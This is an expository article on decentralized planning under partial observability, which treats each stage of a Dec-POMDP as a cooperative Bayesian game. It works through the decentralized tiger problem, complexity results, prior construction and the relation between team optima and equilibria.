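# Cooperative Bayesian games in decentralized planning under partial observability

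## The problem: a team that acts on private information

Decentralized planning under partial observability means working out in advance how each member of a team should act when the members see different things and cannot freely share what they see. The members, called agents, may be robots, sensors, network routers or other decision makers. They share one goal, expressed as a reward that the whole team receives together. A planner with a complete model of the task computes a policy for every agent before the task begins. During the task, each agent knows the whole plan but acts only on what it has itself done and observed.

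*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of two robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can takes two. Each robot knows its own battery level and sees only the cans nearby, and constant radio traffic would overload the office network. Whether a trip to a large can is worth the battery charge depends on whether the other robot is also going there, which the first robot may be unable to see. Teams of Mars rovers, routers in a communication network and rescue crews face the same kind of problem.

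One way to plan for such a team is to treat each time step of the task as a cooperative Bayesian game, a one-shot game in which each agent has private information and all agents receive the same payoff.

### The model

The usual model of the whole task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It divides time into stages $t = 0, 1, \dots, h-1$, and the number of stages $h$ is the horizon. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it as a tuple of nine components:

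- $n$ is the number of agents.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of states of the world.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions $a = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$, with one action for each agent.
- $T$ gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward to the team.
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of joint observations $o = \langle o_1, \dots, o_n \rangle$, of which agent $i$ receives only $o_i$.
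- $O$ gives the probability $P(o \mid a, s')$ of each joint observation after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$.
- $h$ is the horizon.
- $b^0$ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action. The problem is cooperative because the agents share a single reward function, whereas in a partially observable stochastic game each agent has its own (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005, *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*). Agents in a Dec-POMDP do not observe the reward while they act, because its size could reveal information about the state, and the model requires all information to reach them as observations.

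The definition allows communication. For example, one agent may be able to mark a blackboard that another can observe. But marking the blackboard takes the place of another action the agent could have taken, and the plan alone determines what the mark means.

An agent's history at stage $t$ is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. A deterministic (or "pure") policy $\pi_i$ assigns one action to each history that agent $i$ might have. An agent that follows a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its past observations, so the policy only needs to map observation histories to actions. A decision rule is the part of a policy that covers a single stage. It maps the agent's histories at that stage to actions, and a full policy is a sequence of $h$ decision rules. A joint policy $\pi$ lists one policy per agent.

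The planner wants the joint policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[ R(s^t, a^t) \big].$$

Here $s^t$ and $a^t$ are the state and joint action at stage $t$, and the expectation is taken with the first state drawn from the distribution $b^0$ and all agents following $\pi$.

For a given $\pi$ one can compute this number backwards from the last stage. Write $\vec{o}$ for the observation histories of all agents together. The value of being in state $s$ with these histories is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever follows:

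$$V_\pi(s, \vec{o}) = R(s, \pi(\vec{o})) + \sum_{s'} \sum_{o} P(s', o \mid s, \pi(\vec{o}))\, V_\pi(s', (\vec{o}, o)),$$

where the second term is absent at the last stage. Randomized policies exist too, but the team never needs them. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

### The decentralized tiger problem

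*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced a toy problem that this literature uses throughout as a test case. It is a two-agent version of an older single-agent puzzle. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and each arrangement has probability 0.5. At every stage, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door, or listens.

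If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the left or on the right. Each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position resets to left or right with equal probability, and both agents receive a sound that carries no information. The task then simply continues. An agent that was listening cannot tell that its partner opened a door, and even an agent that has opened a door does not observe what was behind it. (A more natural puzzle would end at that point, as Oliehoek and colleagues remark, but this one does not.)

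The payoffs to the team at a single stage are these:

| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

Most of these rewards are sums of individual amounts: −1 for listening, +10 for the treasure, and −100 for the tiger. Two exceptions make this a team problem. The total penalty for meeting the tiger together is half the penalty for meeting it alone, and a treasure found while the partner meets the tiger adds nothing. At the start, when both positions are equally likely, opening the same door has an expected reward of (20 − 50)/2 = −15. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, it is (9 − 101)/2 = −46. The best choice for that stage is for both agents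 to listen, which gives −2.

### Why the agents cannot plan separately

Suppose both agents have listened once and the first has heard the tiger on the left, so it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. If it opens the right door and its partner is sure to do the same, the expected reward is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. If the partner listens instead, the expected reward is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. If the partner always opens the door opposite the sound it heard, the expected reward is about −12.2, because the two agents hear different sides in 25.5% of cases and then open different doors. The first agent's action and its belief about the tiger are the same in all three cases, so the difference in reward comes from the partner's behaviour, which a single-agent planner does not model.

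The partner's behaviour depends in turn on what the partner has heard, which the first agent does not know. Oliehoek and colleagues describe the difficulty as the lack of a common signal on which the agents can condition their actions. The hidden state is a further difficulty. Even if the agents could pool their observations instantly and without penalty, they would still be unsure where the tiger is, but they would hold the same beliefs about it and could agree on a door.

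Acting on private information also rules out the method that makes the single-agent problem manageable. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single agent with noisy sensors can compress its entire history into a belief, a probability distribution over states, and act on that. The team equivalent is the joint belief, the distribution over states given all agents' histories. A planner can compute the joint belief for any combination of histories, but an agent can't compute it during the task because it doesn't know the others' actions and observations. Its policy therefore has to depend on its own history instead.

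Each agent could reason about its partner, but the partner is also reasoning about it, which leads to a regress. In *Game Theoretic Control for Robot Teams*, Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2005) object to running single-robot methods in parallel because these methods leave out the recursive effect of reasoning about other robots' beliefs. Central planning avoids the regress by choosing all the policies at once. Each agent then knows how its partner would respond to any history, though not which history the partner actually has.

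Separate planning sometimes gives the right answer. Over three stages, a lone agent facing the individual amounts above would listen twice and open a door only if both sounds came from the same side. When both agents do this in the three-stage tiger problem, the joint policy is optimal, as Oliehoek and Amato note. But this is luck, and a small change in the payoffs can make separate planning fail. Nair and colleagues tried a variant with no penalty when both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger. Opening that door together without listening then has an expected reward of (20 + 0)/2 = 10 per stage, or 20 over two stages. An agent that plans as though its partner will only listen misses this option, because the payoffs for opening a door alone are unchanged. It listens twice, and two such agents earn a total of −4.

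### How many plans there are, and how hard the search is

Since some deterministic joint policy is optimal, one could in principle list them all, evaluate each and keep the best. With $|\mathcal{O}_i|$ possible observations per stage, agent $i$ has $1 + |\mathcal{O}_i| + \dots + |\mathcal{O}_i|^{h-1}$ observation histories, and its policy chooses one of $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ actions for each. If $\mathcal{A}_*$ and $\mathcal{O}_*$ are the largest individual sets of actions and observations, the number of joint policies is at most

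$$|\mathcal{A}_*|^{\,n(|\mathcal{O}_*|^h - 1)/(|\mathcal{O}_*| - 1)}.$$

The number of joint policies is doubly exponential in the horizon $h$. In the two-stage tiger problem, each agent has three possible observation histories (nothing heard yet, left, right) and chooses among three actions for each. This gives 3³ = 27 policies per agent and 27² = 729 joint policies. With three stages there are about 4.8 million joint policies, with four about 2 × 10¹⁴, and with six about 1.3 × 10⁶⁰. The number grows even faster in problems with more observations. For a benchmark where two robots push boxes, each with four actions and five observations, Oliehoek and Amato give about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ joint policies at horizon 4.

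A problem with a large search space can still be easy if a clever method avoids most of that space. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) showed that no method can avoid enough of it to solve every decentralized planning problem efficiently. Deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

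NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NEXP allows exponential time for the check, so the proposed solution may itself be exponentially long. A joint policy can be this long because it has an entry for every history. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to NEXP and every other problem in NEXP translates efficiently into it.

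The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. The input gives the width of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. One corner must hold a particular type. Because the input states the width in binary, a short input can describe an enormous board, and deciding whether a legal tiling exists is NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a task for two agents. A random process picks two cells of the board, bit by bit, and reveals one cell to each agent. Each agent then names a tile type for its cell. The reward is −1 if the two answers break a rule, for example if neighbouring cells get tiles that do not match or the same cell gets two different tiles, and 0 otherwise. An agent's policy is therefore a complete tiling of the board. Neither agent knows which cell the other has, so the pair can be sure of a reward of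 0 only if both follow the same legal tiling.

No polynomial-time algorithm for the problem can therefore exist, because P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is provably different from NEXP. The corresponding problem for a single agent with noisy sensors is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from P. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most theorists believe, then the team's problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

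The 2002 version of the paper, which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues published under the same title, showed that two-agent planning remains NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. If the agents pooled their observations, the task would be an ordinary Markov decision process, which is solvable in polynomial time, so the added complexity comes entirely from the division of information between them.

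Settling for a nearly optimal plan does not help either, at least in the worst case. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) shows that finding a joint policy whose value is within a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. Fast approximate methods exist for large teams and long horizons, but *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) notes that they cannot guarantee a bound on the absolute error for every problem unless EXP and NEXP are equal. The paper also stresses that these results concern the worst case. On many benchmark problems, its exact method handles horizons well beyond what a doubly exponential running time would allow.

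### Bayesian games and the theory of teams

Methods that do better than enumeration need structure to exploit, and one place to look for it is within a single stage. At each stage, every agent knows something the others do not, all of them act at once, and the result depends on everything they know and do. Game theory models this situation as a Bayesian game.

A Bayesian game consists of $n$ agents, a set of joint actions $\mathcal{A}$, a set of types $\Theta_i$ for each agent, a probability distribution $P(\theta)$ over joint types $\theta = \langle \theta_1, \dots, \theta_n \rangle$, and a payoff function $u_i(\theta, a)$ for each agent. A type is one agent's private information, and a joint type lists one type for each agent. Chance draws the joint type from $P$, the prior, and each agent learns only its own part. A policy $\beta_i$ maps agent $i$'s types to actions. In a cooperative Bayesian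 game the payoff functions are all the same function $u$, so a joint policy $\beta$ has one expected payoff for everybody:

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, u(\theta, \beta(\theta)), \qquad \beta(\theta) = \langle \beta_1(\theta_1), \dots, \beta_n(\theta_n) \rangle.$$

Two features of the definition matter for planning. First, the prior can make types correlated, so that an agent's own type is evidence about the others'. For example, if both agents have listened and one heard the tiger on the left, it should assign probability 0.745 to its partner having heard the same. Second, the payoff depends on the whole joint type, as it should, because the partner's observation is evidence about where the tiger is, whether or not the first agent knows of it. The definition does not include time.

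John Harsanyi introduced games of this kind in the late 1960s to analyse players who are unsure of one another's information and payoffs and who generally want different things. The cooperative case has an older, separate source in economics, where Jacob Marschak began to study teams in the 1950s. Roy Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) describes the standard set-up, in which two or more decisions, each of which may depend on different information, jointly determine a single payoff. Radner's 1962 paper on the conditions for an optimal team policy and the book he and Marschak published in 1972, *Economic Theory of Teams*, gave the field its foundations. In Radner's basic problem everyone decides once, so *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes such problems as a static simplification of decentralized Markov decision problems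 and a building block for them.

In *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) applied Bayesian games to the control of robot teams. They replaced the full sequential problem with a series of smaller, related Bayesian games over time, and used a heuristic to estimate the future reward that a one-shot game leaves out.

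## Building the game for one stage

A planner can build a Bayesian game for stage $t$ once it has fixed how the agents act at all earlier stages. The earlier decision rules make up the past policy $\varphi^t = (\delta^0, \dots, \delta^{t-1})$, where each $\delta$ contains one decision rule per agent. Together with the start distribution $b^0$, the past policy determines which histories the agents can have at stage $t$ and how likely each combination is. In their paper on incremental clustering, Oliehoek and colleagues write this game as $B(b^0, \varphi^t)$.

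### From a stage to a game

The construction has four steps.

1. The agents and their actions carry over unchanged from the Dec-POMDP.
2. Each agent's possible histories at stage $t$ become its types. A joint type $\vec\theta^{\,t}$ lists one history for each agent.
3. The prior gives each joint type the probability that the agents will have exactly those histories at stage $t$, if chance draws the first state from $b^0$ and everyone follows $\varphi^t$.
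4. The payoff is a Q-value, $u(\theta, a) = Q(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a)$. This is the expected total reward from stage $t$ on if the agents have joint history $\vec\theta^{\,t}$ and take joint action $a$.

The game ends after one joint action, but the task usually continues, so the payoff has to include later rewards. At the last stage, the Q-value is the expected immediate reward. At earlier stages, it also depends on what the team does afterwards, and planners differ in how they estimate these later rewards.

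The hidden state does not appear in the finished game. The planner averages over it twice, once to get the prior and once to get the payoffs. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) does the first of these for a one-shot problem about two firefighting agents: it starts from the probability of each joint type in each state and derives the distribution over joint types. For the payoffs, the weights on the states are the joint belief, so the expected immediate reward is

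$$R(\vec\theta^{\,t}, a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \vec\theta^{\,t}, b^0)\, R(s, a).$$

### Computing the prior

To find the prior and the joint beliefs, the planner keeps track of the probability of each state together with each joint history. At stage 0 all histories are empty, and this probability is just $b^0(s^0)$. For later stages, write the joint history as $\vec\theta^{\,t} = (\vec\theta^{\,t-1}, a^{t-1}, o^t)$, which is the previous joint history followed by the latest joint action and joint observation. Then

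$$P(s^t, \vec\theta^{\,t} \mid b^0, \varphi^t) = \sum_{s^{t-1}} P(o^t \mid a^{t-1}, s^t)\, P(s^t \mid s^{t-1}, a^{t-1})\, P(a^{t-1} \mid \vec\theta^{\,t-1}, \varphi^t)\, P(s^{t-1}, \vec\theta^{\,t-1} \mid b^0, \varphi^{t-1}).$$

From right to left, the factors are the probability of the previous state and joint history, the probability that the past policy picks $a^{t-1}$ after that history, the probability that the state then changes to $s^t$, and the probability of the new observations. Summing the result over $s^t$ gives the prior probability of the joint type. Dividing the result by that sum gives the joint belief.

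If the past policy is deterministic, the action factor is always 1 or 0. Oliehoek and colleagues, in their paper on Q-value functions, therefore take it out of the recursion and put a filter in front. The filter $C(\vec\theta^{\,t}, \varphi^t)$ equals 1 if every action in the joint history is the one that $\varphi^t$ prescribes for the observations that came before it, and 0 otherwise. The prior becomes

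$$P(\vec\theta^{\,t} \mid b^0, \varphi^t) = C(\vec\theta^{\,t}, \varphi^t) \sum_{s^t} P(s^t, \vec\theta^{\,t} \mid b^0),$$

where the last term follows the same recursion without the action factor. It is the probability of the state and the observations if the agents take the listed actions, whatever their policy. These unfiltered numbers do not sum to 1 over all joint histories, because each possible sequence of joint actions contributes a total of 1. In the tiger problem there are nine joint actions, so after two stages the numbers sum to 81. The filter keeps only the histories that can occur under $\varphi^t$, and their probabilities do sum to 1. The unfiltered numbers are the same for every past policy, so a planner that compares many past policies can compute them once and reuse them.

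Oliehoek and colleagues illustrate the filter with an invented problem in which each of two agents has two actions and two observations. At stage 1, each agent has four conceivable histories, one for each pair of action and observation, which makes 16 joint histories. Solving the game at stage 0 fixes one action for each agent, so only two histories per agent remain possible, and 12 of the 16 joint histories get probability 0.

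Under a deterministic past policy, one can label an agent's types by its observations alone, since these determine its past actions.

### The tiger problem after two rounds of listening

Suppose both agents in the tiger problem listen at stages 0 and 1, whatever they hear. The game for stage 2 then has four types per agent: LL, LR, RL and RR, where LR means the agent heard the tiger on the left and then on the right. This gives 16 joint types.

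The prior probability of the joint type (LL, LL), in which both agents heard left twice, is a sum over the tiger's two possible positions. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.5, so the probability that it is there and both agents heard it there in the first round is 0.5 × 0.85² = 0.36125. Listening does not move the tiger, so the second round multiplies this by another 0.85², which gives 0.26100. If the tiger is on the right, all four sounds are wrong, and the same steps give 0.5 × 0.15⁴ = 0.00025. The sum is 0.26126, and the joint belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.26100 / 0.26126 = 0.999.

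The other entries differ only in how many of the four sounds came from the left. With three left and one right, the probability is 0.5 × (0.85³ × 0.15 + 0.15³ × 0.85) = 0.047. With two of each it is 0.85² × 0.15² = 0.016. In their paper on incremental clustering, Oliehoek and colleagues give the full prior:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
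| LR | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| RL | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| RR | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.261 |

They also list the joint belief that the tiger is behind the left door:

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| LR | 0.970 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| RL | 0.970 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| RR | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

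The rows for LR and RL are identical in both tables, which is why a planner can later merge these two types without loss.

An agent that knows its own type can use its row of the first table to work out what its partner may have heard. The LL row sums to 0.3725. Dividing each entry in the row by this sum gives the probabilities for an agent that heard LL: 0.70 that its partner also heard LL, 0.13 for each of the mixed histories, and 0.04 for RR.

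Finally, the game needs a payoff for each of the nine joint actions at each joint type, 144 in all. In a three-stage task, stage 2 is the last, so the planner can compute every payoff from the joint beliefs and the reward table. For the joint type (LL, LL), opening the right door together has a payoff of 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 50, or about 19.9. A longer task changes only the payoffs, not the types or the prior.

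### Policies and decision rules

An agent's policy for this game assigns one of three actions to each of its four types. A decision rule for stage 2 does the same, so a joint policy $\beta$ for the game and a joint decision rule $\delta^2$ for the task are the same object.

Take the policy in which each agent opens the right door after LL, opens the left door after RR, and listens after a mixed history. In the three-stage task its expected payoff has four parts:

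| What the agents heard | Total probability | Contribution to the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both LL or both RR | 0.523 | +10.41 |
| One mixed history, one LL or RR | 0.380 | +2.16 |
| Both mixed | 0.065 | −0.13 |
| One LL, the other RR | 0.033 | −3.25 |

The sum is 9.19. Two rounds of listening add −4, so the expected reward for the whole task is 5.19. Separate planning happens to find this joint policy, which is optimal for three stages.

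### A tree of games

A Dec-POMDP with horizon $h$ corresponds to a tree of games rather than a fixed list of $h$ games, because the game at each stage depends on the decision rules before it. The root is the game for stage 0, in which every agent has a single type, the empty history. Each joint policy for that game defines a different past policy and therefore its own game for stage 1. Each joint policy for a stage-1 game leads to a game for stage 2, and so on. A path from the root to a last-stage game, together with a joint policy for that game, gives a decision rule for every stage, which is a complete joint policy.

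In the tiger problem, the root has nine branches, one for each joint action. If both agents listen, each joint type in the stage-1 game has probability 0.3725 if the agents heard the tiger on the same side and 0.1275 if they heard it on different sides. The other eight joint actions open at least one door, which resets the tiger and makes the sounds uninformative. Each of the four joint types then has probability 0.25 and a joint belief of 0.5. These eight games have the same prior over sounds, but they are separate nodes in the tree because each follows a different past policy.

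Past policies can also affect the payoffs. Oliehoek and colleagues prove in their paper on Q-value functions that, except at the last stage, the optimal Q-value of a joint history and joint action is undefined until one assumes a past policy. This is because the reward that follows depends on the team's next decision rule, and the best rule depends on how likely all the possible joint histories are, including those that did not occur.

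The games grow quickly with the stage. An agent with $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ actions and $|\mathcal{O}_i|$ observations has $(|\mathcal{A}_i||\mathcal{O}_i|)^t$ conceivable histories at stage $t$, of which a deterministic past policy leaves at most $|\mathcal{O}_i|^t$. The number of types is therefore exponential in $t$ even after filtering, and the number of policies for the game is doubly exponential. For the tiger problem the numbers are:

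| Stage $t$ | Conceivable histories per agent | Types per agent after filtering | Joint types | Joint policies per game | Games at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 81 | 9 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 6,561 | 729 |
| 3 | 216 | 8 | 64 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁶ |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 256 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Each stage has one game for every joint policy covering all earlier stages, so the whole tree is no smaller than the original planning problem. The tree divides that problem into one-shot problems, and search methods try to find the best path while building only some of the games.

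### Mistakes in the construction

A wrong prior or a policy that uses the wrong information can still produce numbers that look reasonable. For example, multiplying each agent's own type probabilities gives the wrong prior when the types are correlated. This mistake is easy to make because the observation model often treats the agents' errors as independent. In the tiger problem, one agent mishearing the tiger doesn't affect whether the other mishears it, but what they hear is still correlated because both are listening to the same tiger.

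An agent hears LL with probability 0.3725, and the same holds for RR. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.139 for both (LL, RR) and (LL, LL), but the correct probabilities of these joint types are 0.016 and 0.261. The product is exact when at least one agent has a mixed history, because such a history carries no information about the tiger. With the wrong prior, the policy worth 9.19 appears to be worth −20.19, because the prior gives far too high a probability that the agents open different doors. A planner would then reject the optimal policy and have both agents always listen, which is worth −2.

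In some problems, an agent's history carries no information about its partner's. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a class of problems in which each agent has its own local state, its actions do not affect the other's local state, and its observations depend only on its own action and local state. If no outside state variable affects both agents, their types are independent, but the shared payoff still links their decisions.

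The joint belief is another source of error. The planner needs it to compute payoffs, but an agent that knows only its own history cannot use it to choose an action. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) notes that if agents can share all their actions and observations, the problem reduces to a single large POMDP. Without this sharing, a plan that picks the best joint action separately for each joint type is not a policy for the game.

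In the last stage of the three-stage tiger problem, such a plan would have an expected payoff of 17.02. It would have both agents open the right door for (LL, LL) and (LL, LR) but listen for (LL, RR). The first agent has heard LL in all three cases, so it cannot tell whether to open the door or listen. Two agents acting on their own histories can achieve at most 9.19.

An agent that knows its partner's policy can compute a joint probability distribution over the state and its partner's history, which Nair and colleagues call a multiagent belief state. A belief about the tiger alone is not enough, because the agent also needs to predict what its partner will do. After LL, an agent in the two-listen game believes with probability 0.970 that the tiger is on the left. This is the average of the joint beliefs in its row (0.999, 0.970, 0.970 and 0.5), weighted by how likely each of its partner's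 histories is.

Finally, a planner may mistakenly reuse a prior after changing the past policy. Suppose both agents listen at stage 0. At stage 1 the first agent opens the right door if it heard the tiger on the left and listens otherwise, while the second agent listens whatever it heard. The agents can hear the same sounds by stage 2 as when both listen at both stages, but some of the probabilities change. The joint type in which both agents heard left twice has probability 0.093 instead of 0.261, and its joint belief is 0.5 instead of 0.999, because opening the door reset the tiger's position. The joint type in which both heard right twice keeps its old probability and joint belief, because nobody opened a door.

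The second agent can't observe whether its partner opened the door, but it knows the plan and can account for that possibility. If it has heard the tiger on the left twice, it should assign probability 0.59 to the tiger being there, whereas the old tables would give 0.97. If its partner always listens at stage 2, opening the right door has an expected reward of about −36, though the old tables would put it at 5.7.

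## What counts as a solution of the game

A joint policy for a cooperative Bayesian game is a team optimum if no other joint policy has a higher expected payoff. It is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise the expected payoff by changing only its own policy. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2012) defines the solution as the team optimum, $\beta^* = \arg\max_{\beta} V(\beta)$, where $V(\beta)$ is the expected payoff of the joint policy $\beta$.

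Equilibrium matters more when the players want different things, because there is no single number to maximize and a player will abandon a proposed solution if it can do better for itself. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that team members with fully shared interests automatically have an incentive to carry out the team optimum. The equilibrium condition is still useful for teams because a planner can check it one agent at a time, and several algorithms stop once a joint policy meets it.

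### Every team optimum is an equilibrium

The proof needs the payoff that agent $i$ expects once it knows its own type. If its type is $\theta_i$, it takes action $a_i$ and the others follow $\beta$, this payoff is

$$W_\beta(\theta_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, u(\theta, (a_i, \beta_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))) \,\big|\, \theta_i \,\big].$$

Here $-i$ stands for all agents except $i$, and the expectation is over their types. The value of a joint policy is the average of these payoffs over the types of any one agent:

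$$V(\beta) = \sum_{\theta_i} P(\theta_i)\, W_\beta(\theta_i, \beta_i(\theta_i)).$$

Every team optimum $\beta^*$ is an equilibrium. If it were not, some agent would have a type of positive probability for which another action gave a higher expected payoff. Changing the agent's action for that type alone would leave every other term of the sum unchanged, so $V$ would rise by the probability of the type times the gain. This is impossible because no joint policy has a higher value than $\beta^*$.

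Oliehoek and colleagues, in their paper on Q-value functions, also prove that $\beta^*$ is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other equilibrium gives every type of every agent at least as much and some type more. If one did, then for any agent with a type that gains, the average payoff over all its types would exceed $V(\beta^*)$, which is again impossible.

The first half of the theorem, that a team optimum is an equilibrium, is old. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) find it in Marschak and Radner's 1972 book and call it obvious. The converse is false because an equilibrium can be much worse than the team optimum, as the tiger problem shows.

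### Two equilibria of the tiger game

Take the game that follows two rounds of listening, with the immediate rewards as payoffs. In the joint policy worth 9.19, each agent opens the door away from two matching sounds and otherwise listens. To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose the partner follows it and compute the expected payoff of each action for each type:

| What the agent heard | Open left | Listen | Open right |
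|---|---|---|---|
| LL | −95.70 | 3.72 | **11.06** |
| LR or RL | −42.32 | **3.72** | −42.32 |
| RR | **11.06** | 3.72 | −95.70 |

For example, an agent that heard LL believes with probability 0.9698 that the tiger is on the left. If it is, the partner opens the right door with probability 0.7225, listens with probability 0.255 and opens the left door with probability 0.0225. Opening the right door then has an expected payoff of 0.7225 × 20 + 0.255 × 9 − 0.0225 × 100 = 14.495. If the tiger is on the right, the same action has an expected payoff of −99.13. The average, weighted by the agent's belief, is 11.06. Listening gives 3.72 whatever the agent heard, because the partner is equally likely to find the treasure whichever side it is on.

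The joint policy prescribes the best action in each row, so it is an equilibrium. It is also the team optimum. Together with the two rounds of listening, it earns 5.19 over the whole task, which is the optimal value Oliehoek and colleagues report for horizon 3. A better policy for this game would give a three-stage plan that beats that optimum, which is impossible.

Now suppose both agents open the left door whatever they have heard. The sounds do not affect what they do, so the expected payoff is −15, the same as for opening one door together at the start. If the partner always opens the left door and an agent believes with probability $b$ that the tiger is behind it, the agent's options are worth $20 - 70b$ for opening the left door, $9 - 110b$ for listening and −100 for opening the right door. For the four types this gives:

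| What the agent heard | Open left | Listen | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | **−47.89** | −97.68 | −100 |
| LR or RL | **−15** | −46 | −100 |
| RR | **17.89** | 5.68 | −100 |

Opening the left door is best in every row. It beats listening by $11 + 40b$, which is positive for every belief, so even an agent that is certain the tiger is on the left should open that door with its partner. The reward is $-50$ if both agents open the tiger's door and $-101$ if one opens it while the other listens. Always opening the left door together is therefore an equilibrium, although its value is 24.19 below the optimum and it does not use the sounds. Always opening the right door together is an equilibrium with the same value.

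Some joint policies that are not equilibria do better than this. For example, if both agents always listen, the expected payoff is −2. This is not an equilibrium, because an agent that heard LL could raise its expected payoff from −2 to 5.68 by opening the right door.

The team can't improve on the −15 equilibrium unless both agents change their policies at once. If one agent switches to opening the right-hand door after LL, the value falls to −34.41, because the agents then often open different doors. If both make this switch, the value rises to −9.41.

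Pareto optimality does not exclude the −15 equilibrium either, if one compares payoffs type by type. An agent that heard RR expects 17.89 when both agents always open the left door, but only 11.06 under the team optimum. No joint policy gives it more than 17.89, and it gets that much only if its partner always opens the left door, so no other equilibrium is at least as good for every type. If one instead compares expected payoffs before anyone has heard anything, the whole team has a single value, and an equilibrium is Pareto optimal only if no other equilibrium has a higher one.

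### Person-by-person optimality

Control theorists call an equilibrium of a team a person-by-person optimal solution. Yüksel and Saldi (2016) treat the two terms as synonyms in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, and they credit Radner with the basic results on when such a solution is also the team optimum. His theorem dates from 1962, when a journal published *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak (1955).

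The theorem concerns static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member knows. The game for a single stage fits this description because the past policy has already fixed the distribution of types. The actions, however, must be real numbers or vectors. For every joint type, the payoff must be a concave and differentiable function of all the actions together. Concave means that the payoff at a point between two joint actions is never below the straight line that connects their payoffs. (The control literature minimizes costs, so it asks for convex functions.)

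A joint policy $\beta^*$ is stationary if, for every agent and every type, a small change in the agent's action has no first-order effect on the expected payoff:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}(\theta, \beta^*(\theta)) \,\Big|\, \theta_i \right] = 0.$$

Under Radner's conditions, a stationary joint policy is a team optimum. The reason is that a concave function never rises above its tangent plane. For any other joint policy $\beta$,

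$$u(\theta, \beta(\theta)) \le u(\theta, \beta^*(\theta)) + \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}(\theta, \beta^*(\theta))\,\big(\beta_i(\theta_i) - \beta_i^*(\theta_i)\big).$$

We take the expectation of both sides. Given $\theta_i$, the difference between agent $i$'s two actions is a fixed number, and stationarity makes the expected derivative that multiplies it zero. The sum therefore vanishes, so $V(\beta) \le V(\beta^*)$. If the payoff is strictly concave, the optimum is also unique.

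The proof requires these expectations to exist, but they may not when actions are unbounded. Radner therefore assumed that the expected payoff stays finite near the policy in question. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that this assumption rules out some applications, and that Krainak and colleagues later replaced it with weaker conditions.

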